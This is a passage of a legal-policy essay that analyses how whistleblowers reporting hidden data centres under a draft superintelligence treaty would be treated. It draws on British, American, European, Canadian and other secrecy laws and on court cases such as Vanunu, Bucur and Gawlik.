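An agreement on the most powerful general AI systems is a harder case. The draft superintelligence treaty would restrict chips, training and research out of fear of human extinction, whether or not any army is involved. Most of the sites would be commercial data centres. A defence lawyer could argue that such systems have enormous military value and that limits on them are arms limits in substance. A prosecutor could answer that parliament wrote "arms" and that a rule against training a large commercial model does not limit any weapon. The committee's example in 1968 was the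 treaty of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, and the committee had no reason then to consider a technology of this kind. The prosecutor's argument seems to fit the wording better, though a court might be reluctant to call a breach of a major security treaty a legitimate secret.

The rule also covers only commitments "agreed between states," so promises between AI companies would not qualify, and a joint statement by two presidents might not either. The rule would not exempt a German secret that revealed a breach of an agreement Germany had not joined.

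Negotiators could avoid these disputes by naming the agreement instead of a category of weapons. Each party would change its own law so that a breach of the agreement, together with the evidence reasonably needed to show it, is not a state secret when someone reports it to the inspectorate. The draft superintelligence treaty would instead forbid states to prosecute protected reporters but leave national definitions of a secret unchanged. A prosecutor could still call the data centre a state secret and argue that the engineer does not qualify for protection.

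## Who receives the report, and who asked for it

If a prosecutor can still call the data centre a state secret, the charge against the engineer depends largely on where she sent her file and whether anyone had asked her for it. In Britain those two facts can raise the maximum sentence from two years in prison to life.

### The foreign power condition

Jonathan Hall is the barrister who reviews Britain's recent spying laws for Parliament. Hall (2025) explains in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* that an official who leaks secrets normally faces up to two years in prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989. The same leak becomes spying under section 1 of the National Security Act 2023, punishable by up to life in prison, if it meets the "foreign power condition" and the official knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the purpose was prejudicial to the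 safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Section 1 applies to private citizens as well as officials, and it has no public-interest defence for whistleblowers.

Under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person can meet the condition in two ways. The first is to act for or on behalf of a foreign power, which includes doing anything that a foreign power instigates, directs, controls, agrees to, collaborates in, or supports with money or other help. The connection can be indirect, for example through a company, but she must know of it or have enough information that she reasonably ought to know. The second is to intend to benefit a foreign power, even if it doesn't know that she exists. Hall calls these routes "tasked" and "untasked".

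The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) give the example of an intelligence officer who offers to sell secrets to a foreign state. The state declines and alerts the British authorities, who arrest the officer. The officer has still committed the offence, even though nobody asked for the information or paid for it. A volunteer therefore faces the same maximum sentence as a recruited agent.

### Would a report to an inspectorate meet the condition?

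Section 32 of the *National Security Act 2023* defines a foreign power as a foreign head of state, a foreign government or part of one, its agencies and authorities, an authority that administers an area abroad, or a governing political party. The list does not include international organisations. Hall thinks the wording about administering an area could in principle cover a body like the European Union. But an inspectorate administers no territory, so it is very probably not a foreign power.

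The list can also grow. A British law passed in 2026 lets the government designate state-linked bodies, and UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2026) say that some of the law's provisions treat them much like foreign powers. Nobody has suggested designating an inspectorate. Baker McKenzie's *UK National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) lists the first three designated bodies as Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Islamist group and a Russian volunteer corps.

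That does not settle the matter, because the condition depends on whom the engineer acts for or means to benefit, and the recipient is only evidence of that. There are two possible arguments that a report to an inspectorate meets the condition.

A court would probably reject a literal reading of the word "agreement" in section 31. On that reading, a report of a violation to the inspectorate would count as made on behalf of a foreign power, because every foreign member state has agreed to such reports by signing the treaty. The likely reason for rejecting it is that Britain would have agreed to the same reports.

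The other argument about benefit is more dangerous to the engineer. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, a person meets the untasked route if she is aware that her conduct will benefit a foreign power and goes ahead anyway. When an inspectorate catches a country cheating on an arms treaty, every other member benefits. If the inspectorate keeps its files to itself, the engineer can say that the benefit is remote and shared by everybody, including Britain. She could hardly say so under the draft superintelligence treaty, because Scher and colleagues would have its technical body forward every file to the United States and China, whose own verification efforts would build on their intelligence services. A British engineer who had read the treaty would know that China would receive her file.

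Meeting the condition is not itself a crime. As Hall points out, people who campaign for Britain to arm Ukraine or return the Elgin Marbles to Greece also intend to benefit a foreign power. Under section 1, the prosecution must also prove the prejudicial purpose. In the leading case, anti-nuclear protesters had planned to stop warplanes taking off from an Essex airbase. The House of Lords held in 1962 that government policy determines the interests of the state, so the protesters could not argue that disarmament would make Britain safer. The engineer would have a better argument than they did, because joining the treaty was government policy too. A government that hides a data centre has one policy in public and another in secret, and the 1962 ruling does not settle which one counts.

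She would lose that argument if her file contained the chip designs, as it does in version 2. Section 2 of the Act punishes unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets with up to 14 years in prison, and the prosecution does not have to show any harm to the country. The main difference between a careless report and a national security crime is then whether the foreign power condition is met.

Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to bring either charge. Hall considers this an effective check on bad prosecutions in general, but of limited comfort to someone who wants to know beforehand whether an act is legal. A treaty whistleblower faces the further difficulty that the Attorney General belongs to the government she has accused.

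Section 3 of the Act makes it a crime to help a foreign intelligence service with its activities in Britain, but it gives a defence to people who act in accordance with an agreement to which the United Kingdom is a party. Sections 1 and 2 have no such defence. Parliament could add a similar one to them for reports to a named inspectorate, and the engineer would no longer have to guess how a court would interpret "benefit".

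Russian law leaves much less room for argument. Since 2012 its definition of treason has covered passing state secrets to an international organisation as well as to a foreign state. A Russian chemist who sent the OPCW secret evidence of a weapons programme would fit the wording of this definition. The maximum sentence for treason has been life in prison since 2023.

### A newspaper and a rival state

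A rule about recipients ought to treat a newspaper more leniently than a foreign government, but a court can remove that difference, as happened in the case of Mordechai Vanunu. In 1986 Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, gave photographs he had taken inside it to the *Sunday Times* in London, which concluded that Israel had built a substantial nuclear arsenal. Before the article appeared, Israeli agents lured him to Rome, seized him and took him to Israel. In 1988 a court in Jerusalem convicted him of treason and aggravated espionage and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment in 1990.

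Vanunu had not contacted any enemy state, and he said that he wanted to inform the public. But the Israeli offence of assisting an enemy in war includes handing over information knowing that it may reach the enemy, even in peacetime. The offence also requires an intention to help the enemy. The courts found that Vanunu had this intention, reasoning that a person who foresees that publication is practically certain to help an enemy intends that help in law, whatever their motive. The *Explanatory Notes* to the British Act similarly equate knowing that a foreign power will benefit with intending it. Choosing a newspaper gives little protection under such a rule, because foreign governments read newspapers. That choice does matter under German law if the secret is an illegal one.

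Vanunu was not a treaty whistleblower. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its arsenal did not violate it, and a test based on whether the secret was illegal would not have helped him.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Leningrad institute that belonged to Biopreparat, a civilian organisation that concealed a large biological weapons programme. In October 1989 he used a business trip to France to defect to Britain, where he told British intelligence that Soviet scientists were developing weapons from plague, including antibiotic-resistant strains. The Soviet Union had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such work, in 1975. The violation was among the most serious in the history of arms control. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had existed.

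Pasechnik was a traitor by any ordinary recipient test, since he gave his country's military secrets to a rival's intelligence service. But he had no inspectorate to tell, because the convention did not create one and still has none. Its formal remedy is a complaint to the United Nations Security Council, which only a state can make and which the Soviet Union could have vetoed. It seems unfair to condemn someone for their choice of recipient when the treaty doesn't provide a suitable one.

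What happened next supports those who distrust foreign governments as recipients. Britain and the United States raised the matter with Soviet leaders in 1990 but kept it from the public, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev or upset other arms negotiations. Soviet officials denied everything. In January 1991 they let a British and American team visit four sites, where the team met with evasion and found carefully cleaned laboratories. Secrecy may have been sensible diplomacy, but the other members of the convention, whose security was also at stake, had no say in it.

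### The words "or a Party"

The draft superintelligence treaty would have protected Pasechnik. Article X protects reports made to "the coalition or a Party", and a Party is any member state. This covers people who use the domestic channel that the treaty asks each state to set up, but nothing limits them to reporting to their own government. An American could describe a concealed data centre to Chinese officials, and the United States would be bound not to prosecute.

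There is a real case for the clause. An inspectorate may be slow, or the accused state may control it. In the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A member state that receives a report can at least raise a formal concern without waiting for the council. The accused state must then acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. Unlike an inspectorate, governments also have embassies in most capitals and can give a reporter travel papers and somewhere to live. The technical body must forward everything to the US and Chinese governments anyway, so forbidding people to tell those governments directly would protect few secrets.

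That last point is better taken as an objection to the forwarding rule than as a defence of the clause, which has serious faults of its own. Under Article X, the technical body must take precautions to protect the state and commercial secrets it learns. A government that receives a report directly must protect the reporter's identity, but the article does not oblige it to protect the other secrets in her file or even to tell the technical body about the violation. The government could save the report for a trade dispute or send her back for more information, as a foreign intelligence service would have every reason to do.

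The clause would also give spies a defence. An agent who had worked for a rival for years could claim protection for any information that concerned a possible violation. A good-faith requirement would not exclude such agents, since many sincerely believe in what they are doing. Neither the American Senate nor the Chinese leadership is likely to accept immunity for citizens who brief the other side's intelligence officers, and the clause would protect nobody if it kept the main powers out of the treaty.

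A narrower clause could keep most of the benefit while making the inspectorate the normal recipient. A reporter could go to another member state only if the inspectorate had failed to act within a fixed time, or if she had good reason to think the accused government controlled it. The receiving state would have to pass the report to the inspectorate within days and could not ask her to collect anything more. The treaty might also name a few neutral governments to receive such reports, so that they do not automatically go to the accused state's main rival when the inspectorate is blocked. An engineer in real danger may still run to the nearest embassy, as Pasechnik in effect did. Asylum should not depend on following the procedure, even if immunity from prosecution at home does.

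### Volunteering, rewards and tasking

The other question is who started the collection. A volunteer decides on her own what to take and whom to tell. Someone who is rewarded afterwards may also have made those decisions on her own, perhaps without knowing that a reward existed. A tasked person collects particular information because an intelligence service or another body asked her to, with or without pay.

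Whether an intelligence service requested the material matters more than whether it paid, though governments often treat money as the mark of a spy. A volunteer who has discovered a hidden data centre takes what she thinks will prove it, while someone working from a service's list takes what the service needs, which will usually extend well beyond the violation. Such requests therefore increase the danger to legitimate secrets, even if every page is genuine. The service can also decide when the report arrives.

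Payment is a poor guide to motive. Beri and Baker found apparently moral reasons in at least 87 percent of their 30 cases and a financial incentive in 27 percent; some people had both. Rewards were rarely available in those cases, so the low figure for money is unsurprising. But Beri and Baker also cite a study of people who had sued American drug companies under a law that gives successful whistleblowers 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Those people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Self-reported motives deserve some suspicion, but the finding at least shows that a large payment and a moral reason can go together.

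### American rewards for tips about smuggled chips

A bill in the United States Congress shows how a rewards scheme might try to separate volunteers from recruits. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of American export controls, especially the smuggling of advanced AI chips to rival countries. Under the Senate's text, printed in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), an informant would receive 10 to 30 percent of any fine the government collects. To qualify, she must provide the information "voluntarily, without any request" from the Commerce Department or any other government official, and submit it under penalty of perjury.

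The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The last step listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is "held at the desk", meaning that the bill was waiting for further action in the House of Representatives. A House committee had approved a companion version 43 to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that Senator Banks's office posted, named three other chip bills as likely parts of the annual defence bill, but not this one. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

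The bill is a hard case because foreigners would be eligible for rewards. Suppose a technician in Shenzhen notices smuggled American chips in her employer's data centre and tells the Commerce Department through its website. Nobody recruited her, and the violation is real. But she is reporting a breach of American law, which China never agreed to, to a rival government that may pay her. The department could share what she says, including details that identify her, with a "national security agency". The bill normally denies a reward for information obtained by breaking American criminal law, but it has no similar rule about Chinese law. China could reasonably regard the scheme as a way to buy information from its citizens, even if American officials never asked any particular person for it.

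The reward formula limits how far this would go. The technician receives a percentage of the money collected, and so would get nothing if the only culprit is a Chinese state laboratory that will never pay an American fine. The scheme works best against smugglers and companies whose money American courts can reach.

The phrase "without any request" also rules out less than it seems to. The bill would require the Commerce Department to publicise the programme, and the size of each award would depend partly on how useful the information is. Someone who has read the advertisement knows what the government wants and may go looking for it. This still differs from tasking, because she decides for herself what to collect. But the more detailed a public offer is, the closer it comes to tasking. An offer to pay for "evidence of undeclared data centres" leaves that decision to her, but an offer to pay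 for the blueprints of one particular site would effectively be tasking.

A treaty could avoid part of the problem by paying from a common fund to which every member contributes, including the accused state, so that the engineer would not be taking a rival's money. Scher and colleagues do not settle whether whistleblowers should be paid. In their commentary on research bans, they suggest that states could offer asylum and "financial incentives", but in their notes on Article X they warn that people may see such payments as rewards for disloyalty. The article itself includes a promise of "incentives" but no mention of money. Their worry is strongest when one government pays another's citizens, and drafters could forbid that while still letting the inspectorate pay for reports that prove correct.

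### The CIA's appeal to Chinese officials

In May 2025 the CIA published two videos in Mandarin that invited Chinese officials to make contact. One showed a senior official who feared a purge, and the other showed a junior official worried about his family's future. The agency had earlier published instructions for contacting it securely. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said the campaign was meant to recruit people who could help steal secrets, and China's foreign ministry called it a provocation.

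An official who answered such a video would also be a volunteer in a sense, since the CIA had not chosen him. But the invitation is not tied to any violation. The agency wants secrets of every kind, including lawful ones, from sources who will keep supplying them. The official stops being a volunteer at the first meeting, when a case officer, the person who recruits and manages agents, can start giving him instructions.

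An inspectorate and an intelligence service could plausibly target the same person. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how the agency sends its officers abroad requests for particular information, and proposes that all of them learn enough about AI to recognise valuable material. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer giving his own views, observes that many people who work on AI are uneasy about it. Some will care little about which country wins a race if they fear for human survival. He advises telling them that only the United States can ensure careful development.

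An engineer recruited in this way would believe that she was helping to prevent a catastrophe, as a treaty whistleblower does. But the instructions she received would distinguish her from a whistleblower.

### People who do not know they have been tasked

A direction test is hard to apply to people who do not know who is directing them. Suppose a campaign group asks the engineer for delivery records, and a rival state secretly funds the group's work. Under the British Act, her link to the foreign power can be indirect, and she meets the condition if she reasonably ought to have known of the link from what she did know. Hall worries about this standard because foreign services hide behind intermediaries and pick naive people. One of Hall's examples is a person who buys binoculars for a foreign business contact who claims to be birdwatching near a military airfield. Hall suggests that if the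 law produces unjust results, Parliament might drop the word "reasonably" or add a defence for people who did not in fact suspect.

A reporting channel should deny a reporter protection for having been tasked only if she knew about the tasking or deliberately ignored it. Otherwise, any group that advises whistleblowers would put its clients at risk by accepting a foreign government's grant. Hall notes that well-known charities in Britain receive foreign government money, and that the condition covers financial help given for the conduct in question.

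The inspectorate can create the same difficulty. If an inspector reads the engineer's file and asks her to go back for the chips' serial numbers, the inspector has tasked her too. The inspectorate is probably not a foreign power, but the inspector may be on loan from one, and the engineer's government would see an international official directing one of its citizens to take documents. The agreed list of questions that Baker and colleagues propose would help. It could be paired with a rule that inspectors may ask for what a source already knows or has but may not send the source to get more. Inspectors can collect the serial numbers themselves during an inspection.

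The rule also covers reporters whose role changes. An engineer might volunteer one file in March and then collect another in April at a foreign officer's request. The March disclosure should remain protected. A direction test works better when an official applies it to each batch of evidence than to the person as a whole.

### Sorting the five files

Since all five files go to the inspectorate, the recipient test matters only if the engineer sends one somewhere else.

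The direction test picks out version 3, in which she should lose her immunity. The inspectorate should still investigate, since the undeclared data centre is real. Inspectorates already use evidence that governments gathered secretly, and Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of such material on Iran. A state can pass on what its spy found without having the spy pose as a whistleblower.

The test doesn't help an official judge the chip designs in version 2. She might have added them in haste or because someone wanted them, and only the second would involve direction. In version 4 nobody asked her to collect anything, but somebody handed her the documents, so an official who asks about direction should also ask where each page came from. The liar in version 5 passes the test because nobody gave the liar instructions.

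Since the files in versions 1 and 3 are identical, the inspectorate can learn whether someone tasked the engineer only from her or from outside evidence. It could require every reporter who seeks immunity to state whether anyone requested, paid for or supplied the material, and withdraw the immunity if she knowingly lied. A trained agent would lie anyway, so the accused government would then have to prove that someone tasked her. It should have to do so before someone other than its own prosecutors.

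## What the reporter believed and intended

If the engineer's government cannot show that anyone tasked her, the next issue is her state of mind when she sent the file. Officials often ask whether a reporter acted in "good faith", but that phrase combines four separate questions: whether she believed the report was true, whether she had good grounds for believing it, whether her motive was good, and whether she intended or foresaw harm to her own state.

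A reporter's motive, the strength of her evidence and her awareness of who will benefit can vary independently. An engineer passed over for promotion may want revenge and still have photographs of every rack in an undeclared hall. A colleague may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe but be relying on canteen gossip. Both may know that a rival state will welcome the news. European, American and Canadian law emphasize different factors, so they would treat the same case differently.

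### Six criteria from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against 46 states under the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 10 protects freedom of expression. Its first judgment on whistleblowing, *Guja v. Moldova*, came in 2008. Iacob Guja headed the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office and lost his job for giving a newspaper two documents that showed a senior politician interfering in a criminal case. The court ruled in his favour. His employer then dismissed him again, and the court found a second violation in 2018.

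The 2008 judgment set out six criteria. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), restated and refined them:

1. Channel: an employee should normally tell a superior or another competent authority first and go to the public only as a last resort. She may go outside at once if the internal channel is unreliable, if she is likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of her employer's activity.
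2. Authenticity: she must check the information as far as circumstances permit, but she need not be able to prove it when she reports.
3. Good faith: the judges look for a personal grievance, a hope of gain or some other hidden motive.
4. Public interest: this is strongest when the information concerns unlawful acts, weaker for conduct that is legal but reprehensible, and weakest for matters that merely start a debate about whether there is any harm.
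5. Harm: the 2008 judgment considered only the damage to the employer. Since 2023 the judges have counted all the harmful effects of a disclosure, including those on other people and on the public.
6. Penalty: a severe punishment is harder to justify, partly because it frightens other employees into silence.

The judges weigh all the criteria together, and none outranks the others. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC, gave the press fourteen tax returns of multinational companies. The companies' tax practices were legal, and a Luxembourg court fined Halet 1,000 euros. In *Halet v Luxembourg*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by twelve votes to five that the conviction violated his rights. According to Voorhoof (2023), it held that the public interest in the leaked data outweighed the harm.

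In a refinement particularly useful to a treaty whistleblower, the court said that information may be of public interest to other states and their citizens, not only at home. An engineer could argue that every country that gave up an AI project under the treaty has an interest in learning that her own country did not. The Reichsgericht gave such arguments no weight in 1931. But the Strasbourg judges also said that courts must consider what a duty of secrecy is meant to protect, including national security, and that a disclosure can legitimately be a crime.

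The criteria have not changed since. The European Court of Human Rights' guide *Article 10 Whistle-blowing* (2026), which the court's registry updated in February 2026, still lists the 2008 and 2023 judgments as the leading cases. Its newest whistleblowing judgments date from 2024. None of its examples concerns a person who took a state secret to an international inspectorate.

### Eleven cassettes from an intelligence service

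The closest case is Constantin Bucur's. In 1996 he monitored telephone taps for the Romanian intelligence service, the SRI. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bucur et Toma c. Roumanie* (2013), staff filled in the register of taps in pencil and left out the target's real name, the reason for the tap or the prosecutor's authorisation number. Many of the targets were journalists, politicians and businesspeople.

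Bucur raised this with his head of department, who reprimanded him. He then went to a member of the parliamentary committee that oversaw the service. The member told him that the committee would do nothing, because its chairman had ties to the service's director, and advised him to hold a press conference. Bucur took eleven cassettes of recorded calls to support his claims and made them public on 13 May 1996. A military court gave him a two-year suspended prison sentence for theft and for disclosing secret and private information.

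The government said his accusation was false because prosecutors had authorised the taps. Bucur replied that they had written the authorisations after the press conference to cover up the illegality. The Romanian courts refused to order the release of documents that might have settled the matter, and the government would not show the authorisations to the Strasbourg judges, saying they were secret. The judges saw only copies relating to one journalist, and these gave no reason for tapping his telephone.

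The court ruled for Bucur without deciding when the prosecutors had signed. The pencilled register and the choice of targets gave him reasonable grounds for his belief, and the state could not call his case baseless after stopping him from proving it. This matters for treaty reports because the accused government will usually hold the documents that would prove or disprove the accusation.

The judgment has limits as a precedent. The cassettes exposed surveillance of Romanians at home, and the government did not claim before the court that their release had seriously damaged the service. The judges therefore had only a loss of public trust to weigh against the value of exposing unlawful acts. They would face a harder choice over a disclosure about a data centre that trains military systems. Bucur also waited almost seventeen years to win, so the judgment offers little reassurance to someone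 deciding whether to report now.

### The doctor who did not open the paper files

Lothar Gawlik was deputy chief physician at Liechtenstein's only public hospital. In September 2014, after a colleague mentioned an unusual number of deaths, he searched the electronic records and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior was practising euthanasia. Two days later, on the advice of the chairman of a parliamentary control committee, he went to the public prosecutor, and he soon added six more cases.

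Gawlik was wrong. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021), he knew that the electronic records were incomplete and could have opened the full paper files at any time. Two outside experts read those files and found that the patients had been close to death and had needed the morphine for pain or breathing difficulties. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice. As a German citizen, he was going to lose his residence permit without the job, so he and his family had to leave the country.

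The seven judges unanimously upheld the dismissal. They accepted that he had believed the accusation, had no improper motive, and could not have been expected to report first to the superior he suspected. He lost because the charge was very grave and he had skipped a check that would have taken little time. He had gone to a prosecutor who had to keep the complaint confidential, but that did not change the outcome. The police still seized files at the hospital, the press reported the investigation, and the accused doctor's reputation suffered. A false report to an inspectorate could lead to an inspection that harms an innocent state's reputation in the same way.

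In its *Offener Brief an die Große Kammer des EGMR* (2021), the German campaign group Whistleblower-Netzwerk objected that the ruling imposed an unreasonable duty to investigate. The Grand Chamber did not take the case, as the group reported in *Abgelehnt*. The objection is unconvincing because the judges expected Gawlik to open files he could already access, not to conduct an inquiry.

Bucur and Gawlik were both sincere, and neither could prove his accusation. The main difference is that the state kept the missing evidence from Bucur, while Gawlik could have read the evidence he lacked that afternoon. This suggests that the engineer should not lose protection for being wrong about what her government has declared to the inspectorate, because she cannot see it. It also suggests that she should look inside a hall before reporting that it contains ten thousand chips, if her pass opens the door.

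The rule needs a limit, because checking can be dangerous. An engineer who starts entering halls and opening folders may alert her employer, and she will probably collect more information than she needs. A treaty should therefore require only checks that she can make with the access her job already gives her, without taking more documents or putting herself at serious risk.

### Why a demand for proof would exclude most insiders

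Few insiders could meet a rule that required them to prove the violation or lose protection, though a government worried about false accusations might prefer it because it is simpler. In Halet's case, the Strasbourg judges quoted an official commentary on the Council of Europe's 2014 recommendation on whistleblowers, according to which such people "are rarely in a position to know the full picture". Those running a secret programme can deliberately make this worse by splitting up the work.

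To prove a claim, a reporter also usually needs documents that he has no right to take. APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, says with Bucur's case in mind that people will dismiss a whistleblower who has no evidence and probably deny him protection, but that one who brings evidence has probably committed a crime to get it. Bucur said that nobody would have believed him without the cassettes, and the military court convicted him of stealing them.

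Requiring reporters to prove their claims would even cause more secrets to be leaked. A cautious engineer who had to prove her case would copy everything she could reach, because she could not know in advance which pages a court would find convincing. If reasonable grounds are enough, she can send a short description and leave the proof to inspectors.

### The European Union's test ignores motive

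The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is simpler than the Strasbourg criteria. Under Article 6, a reporter qualifies for protection if she used a permitted channel and had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it and fell within the directive's scope. The directive's preamble extends this reasonable-belief test to people who have no positive evidence but raise "reasonable concerns or suspicions", and withholds protection from those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or knowingly report something false.

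The test covers mistakes about the rules as well as the facts. Suppose the engineer correctly counts the chips but does not know that the treaty exempts her site. She would keep her protection if her reading of the treaty was reasonable. Under § 97b of the German code, she could be punished even if her mistake was unavoidable.

The preamble also says that a reporter's motives should be irrelevant, whereas the European Court of Human Rights still considers good faith. *Whistleblowers and confidentiality*, a JD Supra commentary on the Halet judgment, notes that some of the court's criteria are stricter than the directive's, including the duties to act in good faith and to verify information carefully.

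The EU has the better rule on motive, because a motive test is easy to abuse. An accused government often employs or licenses the reporter, so it has her personnel file and can search it for a grievance. It will usually find one, because people who complain about wrongdoing at work tend to quarrel with their managers. The trial then becomes an inquiry into her character, and the data centre she reported keeps running. Romania did not dispute Bucur's stated motive, but a more determined government could have called even his press conference a campaign stunt, since members of a political party attended it and national elections were due that year.

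Rewards and asylum make a motive test riskier for reporters. In its 2008 judgment, the court said that an act motivated by the expectation of personal advantage, including money, does not deserve particularly strong protection. A British prison officer had sold information to a journalist, and in 2021 the court declined to treat him as a whistleblower because the public interest had not been his only concern. The draft superintelligence treaty would offer reporters incentives and asylum. If it also had a motive test, a prosecutor could use those offers as evidence that the reporter had acted for gain.

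In a 2015 report on whistleblowers, the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression argued that a reporter's motives should not matter if she believed the information. Evidence about motive can still help an official judge whether her report is true. Someone who stands to gain a large sum may be more likely to invent a story, so an official may reasonably examine her documents more closely. But if her report turns out to be true, her resentment or debts do not make the violation less real.

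The directive would nevertheless do little for a treaty whistleblower with a classified file. It covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, and under Article 3 it does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their laws protecting classified information. Treaty negotiators could copy the wording of Article 6, but unless they dropped Article 3's exclusion, most of the people they wanted to protect would not be covered.

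### "Reason to believe" in the American Espionage Act

The American Espionage Act of 1917 focuses on the fourth question, harm to the state. The leading case is *Gorin v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1941. Mihail Gorin, a Soviet citizen working in Los Angeles, had bought the contents of more than fifty reports, mostly about Japanese activities in the United States, from a civilian investigator for American naval intelligence. The two men argued that the phrase "national defense" was too vague for a criminal law.

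The court upheld their convictions. It read "national defense" broadly, to include military forces and related preparations. It found the law definite enough because prosecutors also had to prove that a defendant had intent or reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. The court said this required bad faith. It also said that the law does not distinguish between friendly and hostile nations, and that benefit to a foreign country is enough, even without injury to the United States.

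The benefit to other member states is as much of a problem for a treaty whistleblower here as under the British Act, and the more carefully she had considered the consequences, the easier it would be to convict her. A good motive would not help much. Samuel Morison, a naval analyst who sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British magazine in 1984, said he wanted Americans to understand the Soviet naval build-up. He was still convicted, and in 1988 an appeals court rejected his argument that the Espionage Act applied only to spies, not to people who leak to the press.

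American employment law is more generous, though only within American institutions. According to HKS Student Policy Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law*, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees regardless of their intent, but they may take classified information only to a properly cleared recipient in Congress. They therefore may not take it to an international inspectorate.

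### Laws that weigh the public interest

Unlike other standards, Britain's Official Secrets Act does not let a court ask whether a disclosure did more good than harm. Payne Hicks Beach, a London law firm, cites the 2002 case of David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, who argued that his leaks to a newspaper had served the national interest. The court sentenced him to six months in prison because the Act contains no such defence.

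The most generous model is the Tshwane Principles, non-binding recommendations that 22 organisations and academic centres published in 2013 after consulting more than 500 experts. Under the Principles, a public employee who discloses information should be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe it tended to show wrongdoing. She need not supply evidence, and her motive does not matter unless she knew the information was untrue. If she goes public, she should normally have tried an internal or oversight body first and should reveal no more than is reasonably necessary. An employee who falls outside these rules could still ask a court to weigh the public interest in the disclosure against the harm.

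Under the principles, a state also should not keep secret that it has nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, although it may withhold details of how they work. This resembles the German rule on illegal secrets but does not depend on any treaty. It would have covered Vanunu's main disclosure, though perhaps not all his photographs. But the principles' list of wrongdoing does not mention arms treaties, so the engineer would probably have to argue that her government's data centre endangered public safety.

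Canada has put a much narrower version into law. Section 15 of the Government of Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (1985) gives a defence to people permanently bound to secrecy, mainly current and former intelligence staff, who disclose certain operational secrets. The accused must establish it, and the conditions come in this order:

1. She acted to disclose a crime under a Canadian statute, and she reasonably believed that someone had committed it, was committing it or was about to commit it while working for the Canadian government. The judge must decide this before weighing anything.
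2. Before the disclosure, she took her concern and all the relevant information she had to the head of her department or, if that was not practical, to the Deputy Attorney General.
3. If she received no response within a reasonable time, she went to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an oversight body, and received no response from it within a reasonable time either.
4. The public interest in the disclosure outweighed the public interest in secrecy. The judge must consider whether she revealed more than was reasonably necessary, how serious the crime was, whether she tried other routes, whether she had reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure served the public, what interest she meant to serve, how much harm she risked and how urgent the matter was.

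She may skip the second and third steps if the disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm. Parliament last amended the section in 2019, and it had not changed as of May 2026.

Some of this would suit a treaty. The limit on unnecessary disclosure covers surplus information, and the exception for mortal danger allows for warnings that cannot wait. The second step is dangerous, though, because the reporter would have to give her evidence and her name to the head of her department, who may have ordered the violation. Breaking a treaty is also not a crime in Canada unless Parliament has made it one, so she could fail at the first step even if everything she reported were true.

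The defence's worst limitation for a treaty whistleblower is that it covers only two offences. It does not cover the separate crime of giving protected information to a foreign entity, a term that includes a group or association of foreign powers. An inspectorate that belongs to fifty governments could qualify.

### Five files under four standards

The table shows how four of these standards would apply to the engineer's five files if each standard covered treaty violations and reports to an inspectorate, which most currently do not.

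| Version | Strasbourg criteria | EU Article 6 | American "reason to believe" | Canadian section 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the evidence needed | Protected | Protected | Guilty | Protected if she went to her superiors first |
| 2. Evidence plus chip designs | Depends on the harm the designs cause | Protected | Guilty | Probably not protected |
| 3. Evidence gathered for a rival service | Probably not protected | Protected | Guilty | Doubtful, because of her purpose |
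| 4. Forgeries she believes | Protected if she checked what she could | Protected if her belief was reasonable | Perhaps guilty of an attempt | Protected if her belief was reasonable and she went to her superiors first |
| 5. Forgeries she knows about | Not protected | Not protected | Probably outside the Act | Not protected |

The American standard gives the strangest results. The engineer in version 1 is guilty under it, even though she told the truth and took only what she needed. The liar in version 5 probably is not, because invented documents contain no defence secrets, though American laws against false statements might still apply to her. The deceived engineer could be worse off than the liar, because she believed she was handing over real secrets and the Act also punishes attempts.

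The EU test has the opposite weakness. The engineer in version 3 qualifies even though a rival service paid her to collect her evidence, because she reasonably believes it is true and her motive is irrelevant. The Tshwane Principles have the same gap. A treaty that adopted the reasonable-belief test would need a separate rule for reporters acting on an intelligence service's instructions.

Version 2 shows a smaller gap in Article 6, which doesn't address the extra pages. Another article of the directive helps fill it by excusing a disclosure only if the reporter reasonably thought it necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing the chip designs would not meet that condition.

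Canadian law would treat version 4 more harshly than the table suggests if the engineer skipped any of the required steps. Someone bound to secrecy commits an offence by passing on information that would be an operational secret if it were true, and under section 13 it does not matter whether it is true. The maximum sentence is just under five years in prison, compared with fourteen for a genuine secret. The Reichsgericht used similar reasoning when it convicted Jacob over a report it considered false.

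### The sincere carrier of a forgery

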